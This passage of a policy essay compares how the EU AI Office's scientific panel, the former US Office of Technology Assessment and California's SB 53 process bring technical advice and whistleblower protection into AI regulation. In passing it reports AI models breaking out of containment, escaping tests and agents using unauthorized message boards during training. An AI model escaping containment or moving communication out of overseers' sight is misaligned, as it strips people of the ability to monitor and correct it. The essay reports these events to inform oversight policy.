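The Act also gives the AI Office a standing scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise it. The Commission chose the members after a public call and appointed them on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. At least 80 percent must come from the EU and its close European partners, with no more than three from any one country. Most members work in universities.

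Members may not be employees or contractors of a model provider during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Former employees can serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Marius Hobbhahn, cofounded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. This gives the panel some first-hand knowledge from people who do not currently work for a provider.

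At least four of the code's 13 drafters, including Bengio, also sit on the panel. They know what the text was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than a newcomer to conclude that it is inadequate.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). By simple majority, members can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the most powerful class. The alert must give reasons and facts. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes, but it does not have to. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to seek information from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse.

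There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's November 23 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. The AI Office had less need of an alert because it was already using its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it had sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

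The panel influenced the inquiry in a less formal way. After a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed. OpenAI had limited what METR could ask, but in this inquiry the regulator set the questions, and it can fine a company that answers falsely. Its staff still have to judge the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three policy groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their evaluation results.

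### What the code can take in about agents

The code is about models, so the furniture shop, which only uses one, has no duties under it. The shop's mistaken refusals would also be too small to count as a systemic risk. The code is better suited to the Hugging Face breach, since loss of control is on its mandatory list of risks. Providers should also take into account which tools a model can use and how closely people oversee it. The joint paper had recommended that the chairs label such factors as voluntary because they often emerge only when someone builds a model into a larger system. It also recommended removing a reference to logging by the businesses that use a model, citing privacy. Without such logs, a provider may never learn how its model behaves when another business uses it as an agent.

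There is also a legal gap, because the Act's duties attach to models that a company places on the EU market, and the summer's worst incidents happened in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test. Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The AI Office's inquiry may be the first test of that view.

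The Commission has announced no revision of the code, but it expects to review it at least every two years, which points to 2027. Meanwhile, officials are adding to the code through interpretation. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the rules about responsibility for risk, with a checklist for companies. In its *Call for participants*, the AI Office is asking experts about "embedded" evaluations, which presumably means outsiders working inside a developer, as METR did.

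Companies that deploy agents might also share what they know through the Advisory Forum, a separate body for industry, civil society and academia. The Forum met on November 16 and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future work. One of its two chairs works for a small Portuguese AI company. If the Forum takes up agents, the shop's engineer could have something useful to tell it about what happens when a database is busy.

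## Technical advice to legislators: the Office of Technology Assessment and California's AI law

The experts who drafted the EU's code had ten months to settle questions that legislators had left open, but legislators rarely have that long. A member of Congress may deal with hospital prices, farm subsidies and AI in the same month, and the text of a bill can change days before a vote. Legislators also have less help than they used to, and an engineer who writes to one may never learn whether anybody read the letter. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), from the Washington think tank R Street, cites figures showing that since 1985 Congress had cut the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, by 29 percent; GAO, its auditor, by 41 percent; and House committee staff by half.

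### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often relied on advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes him and other members who wanted their own experts because most federal science advisers worked for the president. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

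Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. Congressional committees asked for most of its studies. For each one, the staff assembled a panel of practitioners, academics and groups with a stake in the subject. Panel members criticized the drafts but did not have to agree with one another or endorse the result. As at the NTSB, people from industry contributed their knowledge and the staff wrote the conclusions.

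A finished study set out several options with their likely effects and left the choice to Congress. This caution came partly from experience. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, a director named Peterson tried to set a broad agenda of his own, board members resented it, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, kept to what the committees requested.

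The office produced about 750 studies, papers and workshop reports. Many readers found them balanced and authoritative, but critics complained that they were too slow for the legislative timetable, that some were biased, and that the office served only a small group in Congress. The last complaint points to a design weakness, because an office that works mainly for committee leaders may have few defenders among other members.

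In 1995 the new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress ended the office's funding, and it closed that September. Its farewell publication, *The OTA Legacy*, contrasted its deep technical studies with the Research Service's quick answers. Although the office had an interest in defending its record, later events support the contrast. Congress asked GAO to do technology assessments from 2002, and GAO had completed only 16 by the end of 2019.

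### Fellows, hearings and closed forums

GAO set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The team has since grown to more than 100, according to doc.surf's *Office of Technology Assessment*. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House voted $6 million for this in its 2020 budget, but the final version left the money out.

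Congress also gets expert advice from fellows. Scientific societies have placed researchers in congressional offices since 1973, and the nonprofit TechCongress places technologists there. A fellow who has run AI agents could explain an agent's log to a senator on the day a bill changes, while a study that takes a year would come too late. But outside donors usually pay for these fellows, so it matters who the donors are.

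Hearings are public, and members choose the witnesses. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that the government license powerful AI models. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) reports that later that month, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea.

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues began a series of nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". The guests at the first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Schumer also invited union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers such as Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. Senators could submit questions only in writing.

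Executives may speak more frankly without cameras, but nobody outside the room could challenge what they said. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who objected to the secrecy. Chief executives also seldom read the logs themselves, so the head of the furniture shop would probably not know about the database errors on Mondays. The later forums covered narrower subjects with less famous guests. In May 2024 the organizers published a roadmap that left most of the lawmaking to committees.

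### From a veto to an expert report

California's legislature took up an AI bill before it had expert advice. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Penalties for serious harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

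Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He asked three people to lead a working group: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment think tank; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had recently cofounded an AI company.

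The group published a draft in March 2025, which 24 named experts reviewed, and then invited comments through a feedback form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17 and summarized the criticism and the changes to the draft. People who write to a legislature usually don't get such a summary.

All the named writers and advisers worked at universities or at Carnegie, so the group learned what the companies' engineers knew mostly at second hand. One source was an index that scored 14 developers on openness, using reports the developers had submitted. On average, they scored 31 percent for what they disclosed about reducing risks and 15 percent for what they disclosed about their models' effects after release. The group's main advice was to "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose what they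 know and outsiders should be able to check it. Like OTA, the group did not argue for or against any particular bill.

### Which advice survived

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and the Senate passed it on May 28, before the final report came out. At that stage it mainly concerned whistleblowers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Over the summer Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The table compares the group's advice with the final text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

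| The working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety, security and testing practices, sources of data, and effects after release | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, but nothing about data sources or effects after release |
| Encourage independent evaluation and protect outside researchers from legal threats | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any; outside researchers get no protection |
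| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering more than reports of lawbreaking | Some employees may report catastrophic dangers even if nobody has broken a law |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users | The state accepts both, but has to review only the developers' reports |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone or on general measures of company size, and allow the measures to change | Computing power decides who is covered, and revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties; only a new law can change either |

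SB 53 included most of the advice on disclosure but left out most of the advice on verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes SB 53 as enacting the working group's recommendations, and the act's findings cite the group's report. But the group's influence on the whistleblower protections is doubtful, because SB 1047 already had some and SB 53 contained them before the group finished. The report probably mattered more for the disclosure rules, and it gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 has the same fault he found in SB 1047, since it also covers only the largest models. SB 53's lighter duties probably explain his change of mind better than new evidence does.

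The Assembly committee attributes the last round of changes to "opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the act covers. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups opposed it and three others, including TechNet, opposed it unless amended.

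Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot trace who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press requested the records and received only letters sent to committees. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. By contrast, when the Commerce Department revised its export rule in 2021, it published an answer to each comment. Some of SB 53's supporters and opponents may also not have had time to respond, because the amended text appeared only days before the committee's hearing on September 11.

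Whether this was capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, depends mostly on the audits. A smaller maximum fine may be a fair compromise, but without audits the public has to rely on what companies say about their own conduct, and the working group had advised against that.

### Protection for employees who report danger

SB 53 gives new protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

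The company may not retaliate against these employees or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Few of the other channels require anyone to update the person who made a report.

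California's general labor law still protects employees outside the covered group who report a suspected violation of law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this now includes violations of SB 53. If a large developer ignores its own published safety framework, for example, the law protects any employee who reports it.

If an engineer at OpenAI had noticed in May 2026 that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training, the engineer could have reported it under the general law, provided it broke the company's safety framework. If it did not, the engineer would have had to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and few people would have had cause to fear that from a message board.

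An earlier version of the act protected any employee who reported such dangers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide who is covered, because a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security. The act leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior, and people at outside evaluators such as METR.

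The new provisions do not protect employees who go to the public, and the term "federal authority" may not cover members of Congress. They also give no clear protection to an employee who warns a state legislator directly, though the attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature. State officials can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

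Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, harshly criticizes the result. This criticism undervalues the protection for reporting a broken safety framework, but it fairly describes a contractor's position. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

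The EU's approach covers more people but fewer subjects. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool through which people with professional ties to a model provider can report suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchange messages with officials anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive, which was due to cover such reports from August 2026, protects contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. It also allows people to go public in some circumstances, such as imminent danger. But it generally would not cover reports of a danger that involves no breach of the rules.

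The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close both gaps. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and they could report substantial dangers from AI as well as violations of federal law to federal regulators or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use a contract to waive these rights.

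Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough to make people speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends financial rewards, anonymous reporting, advice for people who are considering a report, and an office with enough staff and money. SB 53 offers no rewards and guarantees anonymity only for reports made through a company's internal channel. The study's evidence is limited because it leaves out people who kept quiet.

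### Carnegie's review of the first year

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026) reviews how California is putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the act as a "critical first step" and a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also finds that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support the second point, since California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported.

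Several people behind the review had helped design the approach they were judging. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the review and the working group's report. Cuéllar co-led the working group and helped write the review, and now works at Anthropic. Ian Klaus helped write both documents, and Dawn Song advised on both. Two other contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the act. Michael Chen works at the state office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, an adviser, works at OpenAI. The review discloses these moves.

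They know the act well, but their criticisms deserve more weight than their overall approval, because they had less reason to criticize it. Their main disagreement with outsiders is about verification. Carnegie's review credits the approach with giving government the power to check companies' claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the act provides no systematic way to check them and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act's text supports ARI, because the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework but no official has a routine duty to inspect one.

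California has since begun to address this. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates state-approved auditors, whom companies may choose to use, and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by November 16 on mandatory verification, auditors working inside companies, and wider incident reporting.

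### Do lawmakers defer too much to technologists?

More technical advice could make matters worse if legislators already trust technologists too much. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that they did. He counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Congress had also required technical experts to lead a task force on giving researchers access to computing power. Only two paragraphs of their 104-page report tried to show that a lack of computing power was keeping people out of AI research. Mittelsteadt thought an economist would have tested that assumption, and that the evidence mostly contradicted it.

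The example is persuasive even if he is wrong about computing power, because the task force should have examined the question. He accepts that government has too little technical capacity, but he objects to officials asking technologists to settle questions outside their field. An OTA panel reduced that risk by including people who would be affected by the results alongside practitioners, and California's working group included lawyers and policy scholars.

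Legislators also departed from expert advice on SB 53, dropping the audits although the governor's own experts had recommended independent checks. The bigger danger may be deference to executives, who are often the best-known technologists and have the most at stake. Altman could tell senators how OpenAI's models behaved in tests. But whether government should license such models is also a question of law and economics, and his company could benefit from a license that new rivals struggled to get. Senators could have asked someone with nothing to gain from licensing whether it was a good idea.
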